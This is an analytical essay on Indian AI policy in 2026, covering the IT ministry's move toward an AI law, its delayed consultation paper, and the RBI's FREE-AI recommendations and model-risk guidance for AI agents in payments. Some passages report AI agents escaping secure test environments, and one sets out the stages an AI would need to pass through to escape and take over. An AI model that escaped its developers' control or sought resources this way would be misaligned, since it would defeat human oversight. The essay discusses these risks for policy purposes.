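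The Deccan Herald article also exposes a weakness in Krishnan's point about white-collar jobs. India has developed as people moved gradually from low-productivity work into structured, salaried roles. If AI removes entry-level posts, people lose that route, and the damage may appear as stagnant wages rather than unemployment. So even a small white-collar sector can matter a great deal to people who have not yet entered it. In June, Krishnan told the IT industry that there was no reason to fear the disruption and that India had to ride the wave, according to Outlook Business' *IT secretary urges industry to grab AI opportunity, deploy solutions across sectors*.

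Policy Circle's *AI hype risks misguided policy choices for India* argues that policymakers are pledging resources to AI without much proof that it works. It cites a survey of more than 48,000 people in which 76% of Indians trusted AI, compared with 46% of people worldwide. Such trust should speed up adoption, but it does not improve the products and may make users slower to notice their failures.

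The argument against a pause holds even though AI's productivity gains are still mostly a forecast. Halting India's own research would do so little for safety that even modest gains would outweigh the safety benefit. The size of the gains matters more in deciding whether to hurry foreign AI agents into payment systems or hospitals, because the possible losses there are much larger and modest gains would be a poor reason to risk them.

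### Sikka's objection: the danger is nonsense

Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the IT services company Infosys, disagreed with Krishnan that the danger is real. Business Today's *'AI ending humanity is nonsense'* (2026), published on 20 September, quotes him on the warnings from frontier laboratories: "Who knows what the reasoning for that is".

A sceptic can make a stronger argument than questioning motives, which does not show that a claim is false. To kill everyone, an AI would have to escape its developers and stay free, acquire money and computing power, find a method that reached people everywhere, and defeat the humans and other AI systems trying to stop it. The agents that broke out over the summer got through part of the first stage. Each further stage could fail, and the whole sequence is less likely than any single stage. The people giving alarming estimates also work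 in a small number of companies and talk to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their estimates independently.

Policy Circle treats the existential threat from AI as paranoia that comes from the same hype as the industry's promises. Such fear also does harm, because India has few officials who understand AI, and those who spend the year on extinction will have less time for voice cloning and bank fraud.

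Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, come close to answering Sikka directly. They accept that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk may have self-serving reasons for backing a slowdown, but argue that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. The two possible mistakes are indeed very unequal, since testing models for a danger that never comes wastes some money and delays some products, while a government that ignores a danger that does come may not get another chance. But without some evidence that this particular disaster is possible, the same reasoning would justify precautions against any disaster that anyone can imagine.

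The agents' escapes over the summer provide some evidence. On 26 September Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped a secure test environment again, and that the company was pausing training for a second time. A repeated escape makes it hard to dismiss the first stage of the sceptic's sequence as a freak accident.

The escapes are much weaker evidence about the later stages, because an agent that leaves a test environment still has to stay free and gain resources. Whether it could depends on how capable the models become, and today's limits are a poor guide to that if Jakub Pachocki is right that AI will increasingly drive its own development.

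"Nonsense" is therefore too strong, although none of this makes extinction likely. The evidence better fits Krishnan's reported position that the danger is real, if "real" means worth preparing for, not already present.

Misuse by criminals is a separate danger, and India has its own evidence of it. In July MeitY and CERT-In released the Digital Threat Report 2025-26 with the finance sector's incident-response team and the security firm SISA. Its central finding, according to The Pioneer, was that six of the seven predictions in the previous year's edition had already come fully true. The time between a new threat appearing and attackers exploiting it had often shrunk from years to months or even weeks. Attackers with few resources could increasingly do at machine speed what once took a specialist team weeks. The Digital Threat Report assesses its own earlier predictions, and SISA, as a security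 firm, has an interest in alarming findings. Even so, the ministry co-released a report that describes AI as moving faster than some of the defences and rules meant to contain it.

### The opposite objection: the ministry does too little

Safety advocates can accept everything Krishnan reportedly conceded and ask why so little followed. India has about 1.45 billion people, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10%, which implies an expected loss of more than 145 million Indian lives. Even if his estimate is a hundred times too high, the expected loss is about 1.45 million. An Indian policy that lowered the chance by 0.01 percentage points would save 145,000 Indians in expectation. They can argue that few things a government does are worth as much, so a ministry that calls the risk real should be looking hard for such policies.

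This calculation uses a personal guess as if it were a measurement, and it holds only if India can change the odds. If no Indian action would change what the American and Chinese laboratories do, the expected benefit is zero, however large the danger.

In his October column, Kumar argued that India does have influence, citing its population, its nearly 17% share of global economic growth, and its standing among developing countries. He wanted India to consider testing and oversight requirements that become stricter as a system passes set levels of capability, much as laboratories follow stricter rules for more dangerous pathogens. The government's IndiaAI Mission would pay for the testing, and India would also work with other countries outside the American and Chinese blocs. Kumar conceded that AI's advance is unlikely to stop, but he wanted India to have a voice in setting the rules and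 a way to check what it buys. Both aims are realistic and compatible with the ministry's decision to keep building.

In August the government's own chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, gave a reason to hurry. He said that people do not generally attend to risks until they become a reality, and that with AI the financial sector would not have "the luxury of time" to react afterwards. IANS reports that he was thinking of recent cases in which AI agents had acted on their own.

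Others think adoption is itself part of the danger. In April, Chiranjib Sen argued in The India Forum (2026) that laboratories were creating superintelligent models without adequate regard for safety, and that it would be unwise for India to "sleepwalk into AI adoption". The essay on the Green Revolution describes a more specific risk. If officials hand their judgement to AI and merely tick boxes to confirm its output, they may lose the ability to govern more advanced systems when those arrive. The essay does not measure this effect, and a well-designed tool might free officials to think harder about difficult cases. But the risk matters directly to the ministry's plan, which depends on people who check AI's output and know enough to overrule it.

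MeitY is also in an awkward position, because it promotes the industry that it would have to restrain. The day before Krishnan's remarks on existential risk appeared, Business Standard's *India key country for future of semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) reported his case for India's chip industry. On 4 December he urged Indian firms to move early into robotics and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines. IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026) reports that he wanted India to create its own products, not just support innovations created elsewhere. A ministry can do both jobs, but a minister can more easily take credit for new factories and jobs than for preventing a disaster.

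In September officials said that advances in frontier AI gave India no reason to pause its research. On 8 October Vaishnaw said that the time had come to regulate AI and promised a consultation paper, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026). The paper was due within a month, but on 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that it was late and that the ministry blamed changes in the most advanced models.

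## How the government came to say that a law may be needed

The government began to change its position on an AI law in June 2026, three months before Jacob Coxon resigned. By late October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was saying outright that India should have one. But as of 6 December the government had not published a draft bill or the promised consultation paper, which would set out proposals for public comment before officials draft rules or a bill.

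### From "not the priority" to "may need"

On 5 November 2025, the day MeitY released the AI Governance Guidelines, S. Krishnan said that regulation was "not the priority today". He added that if the need arose, the government "will not be found wanting", according to Outlook Business' *Govt to Focus on Innovation in AI Space, Regulate When Required*. Six weeks later he sounded more reluctant, telling a meeting of the business association Assocham that India already has many laws and that his "own inclination always is to avoid putting in a new law". The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025) reports that he would make an exception only if a new law was absolutely necessary. Three days later, the government told Parliament that India did not need an AI law at that stage.

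Vaishnaw was the first to depart from that position. On 9 June 2026 the Press Trust of India asked him whether India would pass a dedicated AI law or keep amending the Information Technology Act. He called the subject very complex and said the ministry had taken certain steps under the existing act, but added, "I do think that there is a requirement for a new law". According to Rediff's *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026), his reason was that Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000, when the world was very different.

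The IT Act's age is a fairly weak reason for a new law. Much of the law that courts apply every day is older, and an old statute needs replacing only if it fails to deal with a particular harm. Vaishnaw did not identify such a harm in the published interview, although he may well have had one in mind.

Krishnan followed on 3 July, at a cybersecurity event in Delhi. He said existing law had been adequate for the first concerns about AI because the ministry could make new rules under it, but added, "We may need to make a new law". Rakesh Kumar reports that Krishnan also recalled that he and his minister had always promised to look at regulation when the time was right, and said "it appears that the time is getting right". The headline of The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) is firmer than Krishnan's own words. The article quotes him as saying that "probably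 the time has come to look at" separate legislation.

When reporters asked about timing, Krishnan said that officials could prepare a draft, but that he could not comment on when a law would come out. Free Press Journal's *Time To Think Of Dedicated Law To Regulate AI* reports that he also described drafting and finalising a law as a structured process. Some of his caution reflects his position, since a secretary can recommend a bill but only the cabinet can decide to put one before Parliament. We can therefore infer little from his hedging about how much he wanted a law.

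On 9 July Vaishnaw went further and said that the government would start talking to stakeholder groups and drafting a law. IAPP took this as a sign of concrete action after his earlier statement of intent, but noted that the law's form, scope and relationship to existing acts were still undecided.

The government still took its older position in Parliament. During the session from 20 July to 13 August, the junior minister, Jitin Prasada, told a member that the IT Act is technology-neutral and applies to AI as it does to any other technology. His answer is compatible with wanting a new law, since an act can apply to AI and still deal with it badly, but he was not preparing Parliament for a bill.

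### What the government did in the meantime

While officials discussed a new statute, the government kept using existing laws. In February 2026 it amended the rules under the IT Act to define AI-generated and "synthetic" content. Platforms such as X and Instagram now have three hours to take down such content once a court or a competent authority flags it. Routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational work fall outside the definition. The government later proposed that AI-generated videos should carry a clear label throughout.

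Another proposal, open for comment until 7 May, was potentially more important. Online platforms enjoy "safe harbour", which protects them from liability for what their users post as long as they take certain precautions. The draft would add compliance with the ministry's advisories, codes of practice and guidelines to those precautions, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). A platform that ignored an advisory could then lose its protection. This would let MeitY impose new duties on platforms, including duties about AI, by issuing an advisory, and would weaken the practical case for asking Parliament to pass a law. The change would not clearly cover an AI agent that moves money or breaks into a computer, because safe harbour is about content that other people supply.

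In April the government also set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, an inter-ministerial body much like the one its Guidelines had recommended. Krishnan said in September that the government was considering AI governance groups, which is a little puzzling because it already had one. He may have meant further groups, or the report may have condensed his remark.

### The September statements

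The push for legislation did not peak in September, although Sitharaman and Krishnan were warning about the most serious dangers then. Sitharaman proposed no law, and Krishnan said only that the government's position was evolving. When Vaishnaw called for rules on user safety on 17 September, he added that they should not obstruct new technology, according to the Telugu news site Gulte. On 21 September, MeitY officials promised tighter incident reporting, which the ministry could probably arrange under existing law.

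So the officials committed to less in September than Vaishnaw had in June. Interviewers may have asked different questions. The warnings may also have made legislation harder to discuss, because the ministry's plans had grown out of concerns about deepfakes and cyberattacks, and a law about those would not address fears of extinction.

India's interest in a law predates the laboratories' alarm in September. The alarm may have hastened what followed in October, but according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), Vaishnaw did not say what had prompted his statements that month.

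### The consultation paper

On 8 October Vaishnaw spoke at the Indian launch of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which is about AI. He said the time had come for a regulatory framework and promised a consultation paper within a month. His wording suggests that nobody had written it yet: "I'll request the department to come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper". Krishnan had announced in July that drafting had started, but a consultation paper normally comes before a draft. Either the drafting had not got far or the minister wanted to go back and consult the public first.

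The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reports that the paper was to cover safety in the use of AI, which Vaishnaw called the most important point, along with deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders, skills training and making sure no section of society is left behind. He also wanted a "human-first" approach. Deepfakes got the most attention. He called them a nuisance that could cause huge problems, and said people were finding them harder and harder to tell from genuine content.

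Some of these subjects fit awkwardly in a regulatory paper. For example, a government can pay for courses to train workers without an AI statute. He did not name loss of human control over AI, which the Guidelines had listed as a risk, though "safety" could be read broadly enough to include it.

Vaishnaw attached two conditions. The first was that law alone cannot regulate AI, so India needs a "techno-legal" solution. The government uses this term for enforcing rules partly through technical measures built into systems. The proposed label on AI-generated videos is a simple example, because a rule would require the label and software would add it.

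The second condition was that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" for the risks. This could mean that companies will pay when their products cause harm, or that they will mostly regulate themselves. The published remarks don't make clear which he meant.

It was also unclear whether he was promising a statute. He said the paper "will form the basis for the regulations on AI" (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). The ministry can issue rules under the IT Act without a new act of Parliament, as it did in February, so "regulations" could have meant rules of that kind.

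In the same speech he said the government expected to need 10,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and had already invited bids for a five-year supply, starting with 5,000. At that point the department had been asked for the paper on safety but had not yet produced it.

On 23 October Vaishnaw told the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold and that India should come up with a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). This was the clearest official statement in favour of legislation so far. He named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but he set out no duties for them and said only that human oversight should extend across AI systems and their uses. The published accounts don't explain what the threshold was, and without a definition Parliament has little idea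 of what the law is supposed to prevent.

As his language about the law became firmer, his deadline became looser. "Within a month" had turned into "the coming weeks", with no date.

The original deadline passed on 8 November. The following evening, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to favour Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. It could do much of this through its own purchasing, without a law.

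By 6 December, when Hindustan Times reported the delay, the paper was four weeks late. MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models, and the newspaper mentioned global concerns about AI and encryption as context. Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and government records. If AI made it easier to break, a paper mainly about deepfakes would miss a much larger problem. It is unclear when the paper will appear.

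The ministry's explanation is only partly convincing. A few weeks' revision is worthwhile if it avoids the embarrassment of publishing proposals that the next model makes obsolete. But advanced models change all the time, so the ministry could give the same reason for delay next month and the month after. A consultation paper also isn't binding, so if officials are unsure how to deal with the newest models, they could say so in the paper and ask for suggestions.

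### From a consultation paper to an act

Even a prompt paper would have been an early step. The usual route from there is as follows:

1. The ministry collects comments on the paper and drafts a bill.
2. It publishes the draft for further comment. A 2014 government policy calls for at least 30 days, though ministries often skip this.
3. Other ministries give their views, the law ministry checks the text, and the cabinet approves it.
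4. A minister introduces the bill in either house of Parliament, which may send it to a committee for study.
5. Both houses pass the bill and the President signs it.
6. The government writes detailed rules and announces when each part of the act takes effect.

India's data-protection law, which MeitY also handled, went through nearly all of this, and some of it twice.

| Date | Stage of the data-protection law |
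|---|---|
| November 2017 | An expert committee publishes a white paper for comment |
| July 2018 | The committee submits a draft bill |
| December 2019 | The government introduces a bill, and Parliament sends it to a joint committee |
| December 2021 | The joint committee reports, proposing dozens of changes |
| August 2022 | The government withdraws the bill |
| November 2022 | MeitY publishes a new, shorter draft |
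| August 2023 | Parliament passes the new bill and the President signs it |
| November 2025 | The government issues the rules |
| May 2027 | The act takes full effect |

The act came more than five and a half years after the white paper. In *Technology Law Policy 2026*, the law firm Nishith Desai Associates still expected its implementation to be one of the main areas of regulatory activity in 2026. According to IAPP, the act takes full effect on 13 May 2027, almost nine and a half years after the white paper. If the AI paper came out in early 2027 and the law moved at the same speed, India would have an AI act in the second half of 2032 and might not fully enforce it until 2036.

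That is probably too pessimistic. Most of the delay came from the first bill, which spent two years in committee before the government gave up on it. The second attempt took less than nine months from draft to signature, including only a week in Parliament. MeitY's online gaming law was quicker still. The government introduced it on 20 August 2025, both houses had passed it by the next day, and the President signed it on 22 August.

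So Parliament is unlikely to be the obstacle if the government knows what it wants. Deciding that is the slow part, and the missing consultation paper belongs to this stage. But a bill that Parliament passes in two days gets almost no scrutiny, and mistakes in an AI law could be hard to spot in advance.

### A change of policy, or only a signal?

There are good reasons to think the government really has changed its mind. Its statements moved in one direction, from a preference for avoiding new laws in December 2025 to a call for one in October 2026. Both the minister and his top civil servant expressed the new view repeatedly. Doing so caused them some political harm, because they had to abandon a position the government had recently taken in Parliament. Vaishnaw has also said in public that the risks have crossed a threshold, so he would find it awkward to explain later why India doesn't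 need a law.

On a sceptical reading, talk of a law is useful to the government even if no law follows. It reassures the public and puts pressure on technology companies to behave. It is also easy, because the government doesn't have to choose between the companies that want light rules and the critics who want strict ones until there is a draft.

India's record supports the sceptics. In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that mentioned "regulation of high-risk AI systems". Almost a year of quiet followed, according to November 2024 research by the think tank Carnegie India. In March 2024 the government issued an advisory requiring companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models, with immediate effect, but withdrew it after sharp criticism. The bill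 outlined in the 2023 blueprint has still not appeared.

Another government paper on AI is also overdue. A government committee on AI and copyright finished one working paper in December 2025 and said the second would follow in two months, but had still not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). That committee sits under the commerce ministry, so MeitY is not to blame, but the delay suggests that missed deadlines are fairly ordinary in Indian AI policy and that the consultation paper's four-week delay need not mean a change of mind.

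The officials probably believe that India needs a law, but they have not decided what it should do. This would explain the long list of topics in October, the undefined threshold and the absence of any proposed duties. It would also explain the delay better than the idea that the exercise was for show, since a ministry that only wanted to send a signal could have published a vague paper on time. A draft bill with specific obligations and penalties would be much better evidence of commitment than another speech.

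The government might also regulate AI through a broader new law. After Vaishnaw's June interview, IAPP suggested that he might include AI in the overhaul of the IT Act, which has been in preparation for some time. He had complained that the act dates from 2000, and a general replacement with a chapter on AI would address that. But such a bill would also have to settle long-running disputes about social media and online content, so it could easily take longer than a short law on AI alone.

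## The case for relying on existing laws and sector regulators

Opponents of a dedicated AI law can accept every risk that Sitharaman listed and still argue that India should leave oversight of AI to its existing regulators. AI causes different harms in different industries, and a regulator that knows an industry can act sooner than Parliament. AI might also change before a detailed law written now takes effect, leaving the law out of date.

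Finance is a good test of this argument because the RBI is a powerful regulator that has been working on AI rules since at least 2024. If the approach fails in banking, it is unlikely to succeed in recruitment or education, where no regulator has comparable powers.

### Different uses cause different harms

Rohit Jain, a deputy governor of the RBI, spoke at the Global Fintech Fest on 9 September 2026, two days before Sitharaman. In *Emerging Technologies in Finance* (Jain, 2026), he argued that regulators should not treat a tool that summarises internal documents like a system that approves loans or moves money by itself. Like Sitharaman, he wanted more checking and human oversight where the consequences were more serious.

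The remedies differ as well. A person whose loan application is rejected needs a reason and a way to appeal. If a payment agent malfunctions, stopping it is more urgent than explaining the fault. A hospital would want clinical evidence before using a diagnostic tool on patients. A single law could set separate rules for each of these cases, but it would in effect be several laws combined. It could instead impose a general duty, such as taking reasonable care, and leave courts and regulators to decide what that means in each industry.

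The RBI's FREE-AI committee on AI in finance made a similar point in August 2025. Its report, RBI (2025), calls the European Union's AI Act a "centralised omnibus law" and cites expert opinion that this approach gains consistency but loses flexibility. That is a little unfair to the Act, which, as the committee noted, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk.

The variety of AI harms is a good reason not to write detailed rules for every industry into one statute, but a much weaker reason to reject a short statute that sets a few general duties and leaves the details to regulators.

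### Same activity, same risk, same treatment

At the same fair on 10 September, the RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, summed up its general approach as "same activity, same risk, same regulatory treatment", whoever performs the activity (Malhotra, 2026, *Shaping the Next Decade of Finance*). A bank and a start-up that both make small loans should meet similar standards. If a bank must treat borrowers fairly, it must do so whether a clerk or a computer turns them down.

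The RBI does not have to define AI before it can act, because a rule about lending applies to any technology that lenders adopt. A statute about AI would need a definition, which could be too narrow to cover new systems or so broad that it covers ordinary software.

Malhotra qualified the principle in two ways. The RBI adjusts its demands to what an institution can manage, and it regulates lightly while an innovation is new and its risks are contained. It steps in when an activity grows large enough to threaten the financial system or when customers need protection.

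Waiting for scale makes sense for a start-up with a few thousand customers. It is riskier with AI agents, because a company can add one to an app that millions of people already use. The activity could become large before the RBI treats it as large.

The RBI also leaves some of the work to self-regulatory organisations. In the same speech, Malhotra recognised the United FinTech Forum as the second such body for financial technology firms. These organisations write baseline standards and put their members' views to the regulator. The FREE-AI committee wanted them to draft model AI policies for small firms and help the industry share lessons from its failures. This would help small lenders that employ no AI specialists. However, an organisation that represents firms is badly placed to stop them from selling a profitable product, so it can supplement the RBI's supervision but not replace it.

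### What the FREE-AI committee recommended

Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay, chaired the FREE-AI committee. Its members included Balaraman Ravindran, who later chaired the committee that reused FREE-AI's seven principles in the AI Governance Guidelines. The first 13 of the FREE-AI report's 26 recommendations promote AI in finance, for example through shared data and computing power, and the other 13 deal with risk. The report suggests an initial RBI fund of ₹50 billion to help pay for the first 13.

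The committee wanted each institution's board to approve an AI policy that sorts uses by risk. It suggested classing document summaries as low risk, customer chatbots as medium risk, and lending decisions and agents that move customers' money as high risk. People would have to oversee medium- and high-risk uses. Customers should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to ask for a person instead. Banks should be able to shut a system down instantly if it might do significant harm.

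Its most original proposal is that when AI harms a customer, the bank would always pay compensation, but the RBI would not automatically impose the full range of penalties for a first failure. The bank would qualify for this leniency only if it had taken precautions such as independent audits, incident reports and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Repeat offenders and grossly negligent banks would not qualify.

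This is a sensible compromise for ordinary mistakes. A bank that expects punishment for every error has a reason to hide them, and the customer gets the money either way. The proposal works less well where a first failure could be enormous, since an AI agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone can learn from it. The committee did not list the size of a first failure as a ground for refusing leniency, though supervisors would keep some discretion.

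The committee also had information that is hard to get without a sector regulator. The RBI surveyed 612 institutions, which hold close to 90% of the assets of the firms it supervises, and found that 127 of them (about 21%) were using or developing AI. It then asked those 127 about their safeguards.

| Safeguard | Share of AI-using institutions that had it |
|---|---|
| A person involved in the system's decisions | 28% |
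| Monitoring for drift, where a model or its data changes over time | 21% |
| Audit logs | 18% |
| Real-time monitoring of performance | 14% |

These figures support both sides of the debate. They show that a regulator can find out what firms are doing and aim its rules at the gaps. But all 127 institutions were already subject to the RBI's general rules on technology and risk, and most still kept no audit log for their AI, so general rules had not been enough even in the most closely supervised industry. In a second, more detailed survey, 85% of respondents said they needed a regulatory framework.

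The committee found gaps in the RBI's rules too. The outsourcing rules, for instance, did not explicitly require a bank's contract with a contractor that uses AI to cover AI risks. The committee still thought India's general laws were sufficient for the risks at the time. It was writing a year before the agent attacks of summer 2026, and most of the institutions in the survey then relied on fairly simple models.

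### What a bank has to do before it uses a model

The RBI turned many of these ideas into guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank relies on a model that is wrong, misused or out of date. It published a draft on 24 June 2026 covering 11 kinds of institution, from commercial banks to credit information companies (RBI, 2026). Reuters' *RBI proposes guidelines for banks to manage AI risks* (2026) highlighted the draft's requirements for board-approved policies and inventories of models. The RBI issued the guidance on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026).

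The text of the draft, RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), defines a model so broadly that a spreadsheet counts if a bank uses it to set the interest rate on loans. Suppose that a bank wants to buy an AI agent that handles customers' payments. Under the draft, it should take roughly these steps:

1. Record the agent in an inventory, with its owner, its purpose and the other models it depends on. The bank should not use any model that is missing from the inventory.
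2. Rate its risk by its importance, its complexity and how much it does by itself. A simple design should not pull down the rating of a very important model.
3. Investigate the supplier, and sign a contract that provides technical documents, a way to leave, and audit rights for both the bank and the RBI.
4. Test the agent independently, even if the supplier has already certified it. The tests should include abnormal inputs and deliberate manipulation.
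5. Get approval from the risk committee of the bank's board if the agent is high risk.
6. Add controls before launch. These include a kill switch, trained staff who can overrule the agent, and defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads.
7. Keep monitoring the agent, review its rating at least once a year, and test it again after any material change.

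The final version keeps the main duties. EconoTimes reports that institutions remain accountable for models they buy, should arrange independent validation, and need controls that let people override or deactivate an AI system.

This is far more specific than anything the government has said about a dedicated law. It also turns several of Sitharaman's requests of 11 September into a procedure, including her call for boards to know where their institutions use AI. Malhotra (2026) had asked banks for much the same in August in *Winning in the AI Era*, telling them to treat a complete inventory of their AI, including AI inside suppliers' products, as an immediate priority.

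The draft guidance is weaker than it looks, however. It nearly always says that a bank "should" do something, and the RBI's binding directions prevail where the two conflict. Few banks would lightly ignore their supervisor, but the RBI may find it harder to punish a breach of guidance than a breach of a direction.

Independent testing will also be difficult for the most advanced models. A bank can check how an agent handles thousands of sample payments, but it can do little to establish how a frontier model will behave in unforeseen situations, since even the laboratories can't reliably do that. The draft partly allows for this difficulty. If a supplier does not disclose enough about its model, the bank should identify and reduce the resulting risks, for example by limiting how it uses the model.

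Malhotra said in September that the RBI was working towards a comprehensive AI governance framework for finance. The FREE-AI committee had recommended a single document that would explain how existing rules apply to AI and add whatever was missing. The December guidance says that further AI requirements may follow, but the RBI has given no timetable.

### How fast a shared fault could spread

Jain named three main concerns about new technology in finance: speed, concentration and opacity. Automated systems act faster than people can respond, so he thought institutions must be able to detect and contain errors as well as prevent them. Concentration means that many banks may depend on the same few suppliers of models and cloud computing. Opacity means that nobody can fully explain a model's decisions, but he said an institution that outsources computation is still responsible for the consequences.

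Speed and concentration pose a greater risk together than separately. Mishra (2026), a former executive director of the RBI, warned in August in *AI in Banking Promises Better Risk Control but New Systemic Faultlines* that shared models and opaque vendors could make the whole financial system fragile. Sitharaman expressed much the same worry about "systemic fragility".

Time matters because a fault shared by many AI agents could quickly produce a large number of wrong payments. Malhotra put UPI's traffic at about 24 billion transactions a month, which is about 9,260 a second over a 30-day month. If AI agents started a hypothetical 1% of these, and all of those agents shared a fault that made every payment wrong, they would make about 93 faulty payments a second.

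| Time until the agents stop | Faulty payments |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | about 930 |
| 1 minute | about 5,600 |
| 10 minutes | about 55,600 |
| 1 hour | about 333,000 |

The 1% share is invented, and a real fault would probably spoil only some payments. But the calculation uses the average rate over a month, and traffic would be higher at a busy hour.

Asking a person to approve every payment would prevent most of the damage, but it isn't practical. If each check took one minute, about 5,600 people would have to be checking payments at any given moment. Banks could reserve human approval for large or unusual payments.

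A kill switch that staff must operate is too slow by itself. If staff needed ten minutes to notice a fault and find its cause, the agents would make 55,600 faulty payments before they were stopped. The draft guidance calls for systems that detect abnormal patterns of use. If one of these stopped the agents automatically within ten seconds, the number of faulty payments would fall to about 930.

Limits that the agent cannot change are probably the best protection, because they work before anyone notices a problem. A bank could cap how much an agent may spend in a day and how many new recipients it may pay. If each agent could make only two payments a day, 10,000 faulty agents could make at most 20,000 wrong payments daily.

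Testing might catch the fault before launch, but suppliers update their models, and a new version can introduce a new fault at every bank on the same day. The draft therefore asks banks to define what a supplier may update automatically and to monitor such models more closely. Using several suppliers would also help, because a fault in one supplier's model would then reach only some of the agents.

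All of these safeguards work within a single bank. If ten banks shared the fault, each would have to discover it and switch off its own agents, unless somebody warned them all. The RBI designed its proposed Digital Payments Intelligence Platform to catch criminals by sharing information about fraud between institutions in near real time, but it could perhaps carry warnings about faulty agents too.

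The RBI's draft guidance lets banks set the important numbers themselves. It calls for a kill switch without saying how quickly it must work, so a bank with a ten-minute switch could argue that it had complied. This is a drawback of the flexible approach, which Malhotra defended in August on the grounds that a large bank with its own models faces different risks from a small one using a supplier's product. That is a good reason to let banks choose most of their controls, but the RBI could reasonably set a maximum response time for kill switches on all payment agents.

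### Regulating too early or too late

Jain saw no perfect time to regulate AI. A regulator that acts too early may write detailed rules for a technology it does not understand, or for a design that changes before the rules take effect. If it acts too late, the technology may be widespread before anyone understands the risks. He wanted regulators to be firm about outcomes such as fairness and customer protection, and humble about predicting the technology. Companies could test new products in regulatory sandboxes, under supervision and within set limits.

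Recent history supports his worry about acting too early. When the RBI surveyed institutions in the first half of 2025, most of those using AI had simple rule-based systems or moderately complex models. A law based on that evidence would have dealt mainly with credit scoring and chatbots. By September 2026, Jain was talking about systems that approve credit and carry out transactions on their own.

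Measures of size can also go out of date. According to the FREE-AI committee, the European law judges a model's impact partly by its size and the computing power behind it. The committee also noted that small models were improving quickly, so a threshold that catches the most dangerous models today may miss equally capable ones later. A regulator can revise a threshold in its own guidance without going to Parliament.

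It may not do so promptly, since sector regulators, like Parliament, can let their rules become outdated. The December guidance replaced a chapter on credit risk models that the RBI had issued in October 2002. The RBI had published an earlier draft on model risk in 2024, so the final version took at least two years.

Sector regulators have still been quicker than the IT ministry this year. The RBI went from the June draft to final guidance in just over five months. In July it published draft norms on data governance, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to appoint data owners, data stewards, data custodians* (2026). The ministry has yet to publish its consultation paper.

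The government's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, gave a reason to value this speed when he warned on 7 August that finance would have no time to react to AI risks afterwards. In the same speech he told firms not to give up existing safeguards for productivity. "We should not lose what we already have", IANS quotes him as saying. He thought a balanced judgement of AI's costs and benefits would have to wait until the enthusiasm in financial markets died down.

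His warning supports relying on whichever body can act first, which at present is the RBI. But it also counts against the RBI's policy of regulating lightly until an activity grows large. If there is no time to react afterwards, some controls on agents have to be in place before agents are widely used. Jain accepted this reasoning for quantum computers, which may one day break current encryption, and said that regulators should not wait for a future weakness to become a crisis. His speech came a day after Jacob Coxon's resignation, but he did not discuss AI escaping human control. The omission is understandable because his subject was finance, but it shows how a danger to everyone can fall outside every regulator's remit.

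### Industries without an RBI

If India relied on sector regulators alone, people's protection would depend on which industry had harmed them. The RBI can inspect a bank, demand its records and restrict its business, but no regulator has similar powers over a recruitment agency that uses an AI agent to reject job applicants.

Supporters of the current approach can reply that a law does not create expertise. The FREE-AI committee thought that even financial regulators needed training in AI, and a new AI regulator would have to learn about banking, medicine and recruitment all at once. On this view, the government should strengthen weak regulators one by one.

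That is good advice about enforcement, but it greatly weakens the argument that relying on existing laws is faster. Parliament may have to amend a weak regulator's founding act to strengthen it, and would have to pass a new act for a sector with no regulator. The RBI's success in banking therefore does little to protect job applicants. A general statute could give people a right to compensation in court, even where no regulator exists.

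### Firms that fall between regulators

Malhotra acknowledged this problem in finance itself. He said that many financial technology firms may be outside prudential regulation, the rules that keep financial institutions sound, "and rightly so", because heavy rules would burden young companies. He also cautioned firms against building a business around the gaps between regulatory categories, which suggests that the gaps exist and that some firms are tempted to use them.

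The RBI replies that it regulates activities, and that a firm outside its authority usually needs a partner that is subject to it. If a shopping app offers loans from a bank, the RBI can hold the bank responsible for the model that approves the loans. Malhotra warned that companies that try to escape the rules eventually become subject to them.

This works when the licensed partner controls the AI, but much less well when the customer does. Suppose a customer lets a technology company's general-purpose agent pay bills from a bank account. The bank has not bought or tested the agent, and may not know it exists. The model risk guidance covers models that a regulated institution uses, so it would not obviously cover this agent.

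The June list of 11 kinds of institution also omits payment system operators, such as the one that runs UPI. The RBI supervises payments under other powers, so it could probably extend similar duties to these operators without waiting for Parliament. It could also require banks to apply spending limits to any AI agent that uses an account, whoever made the agent. Sector regulators can close many such gaps, provided they find them before harm occurs.

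### Developers that no sector regulator supervises

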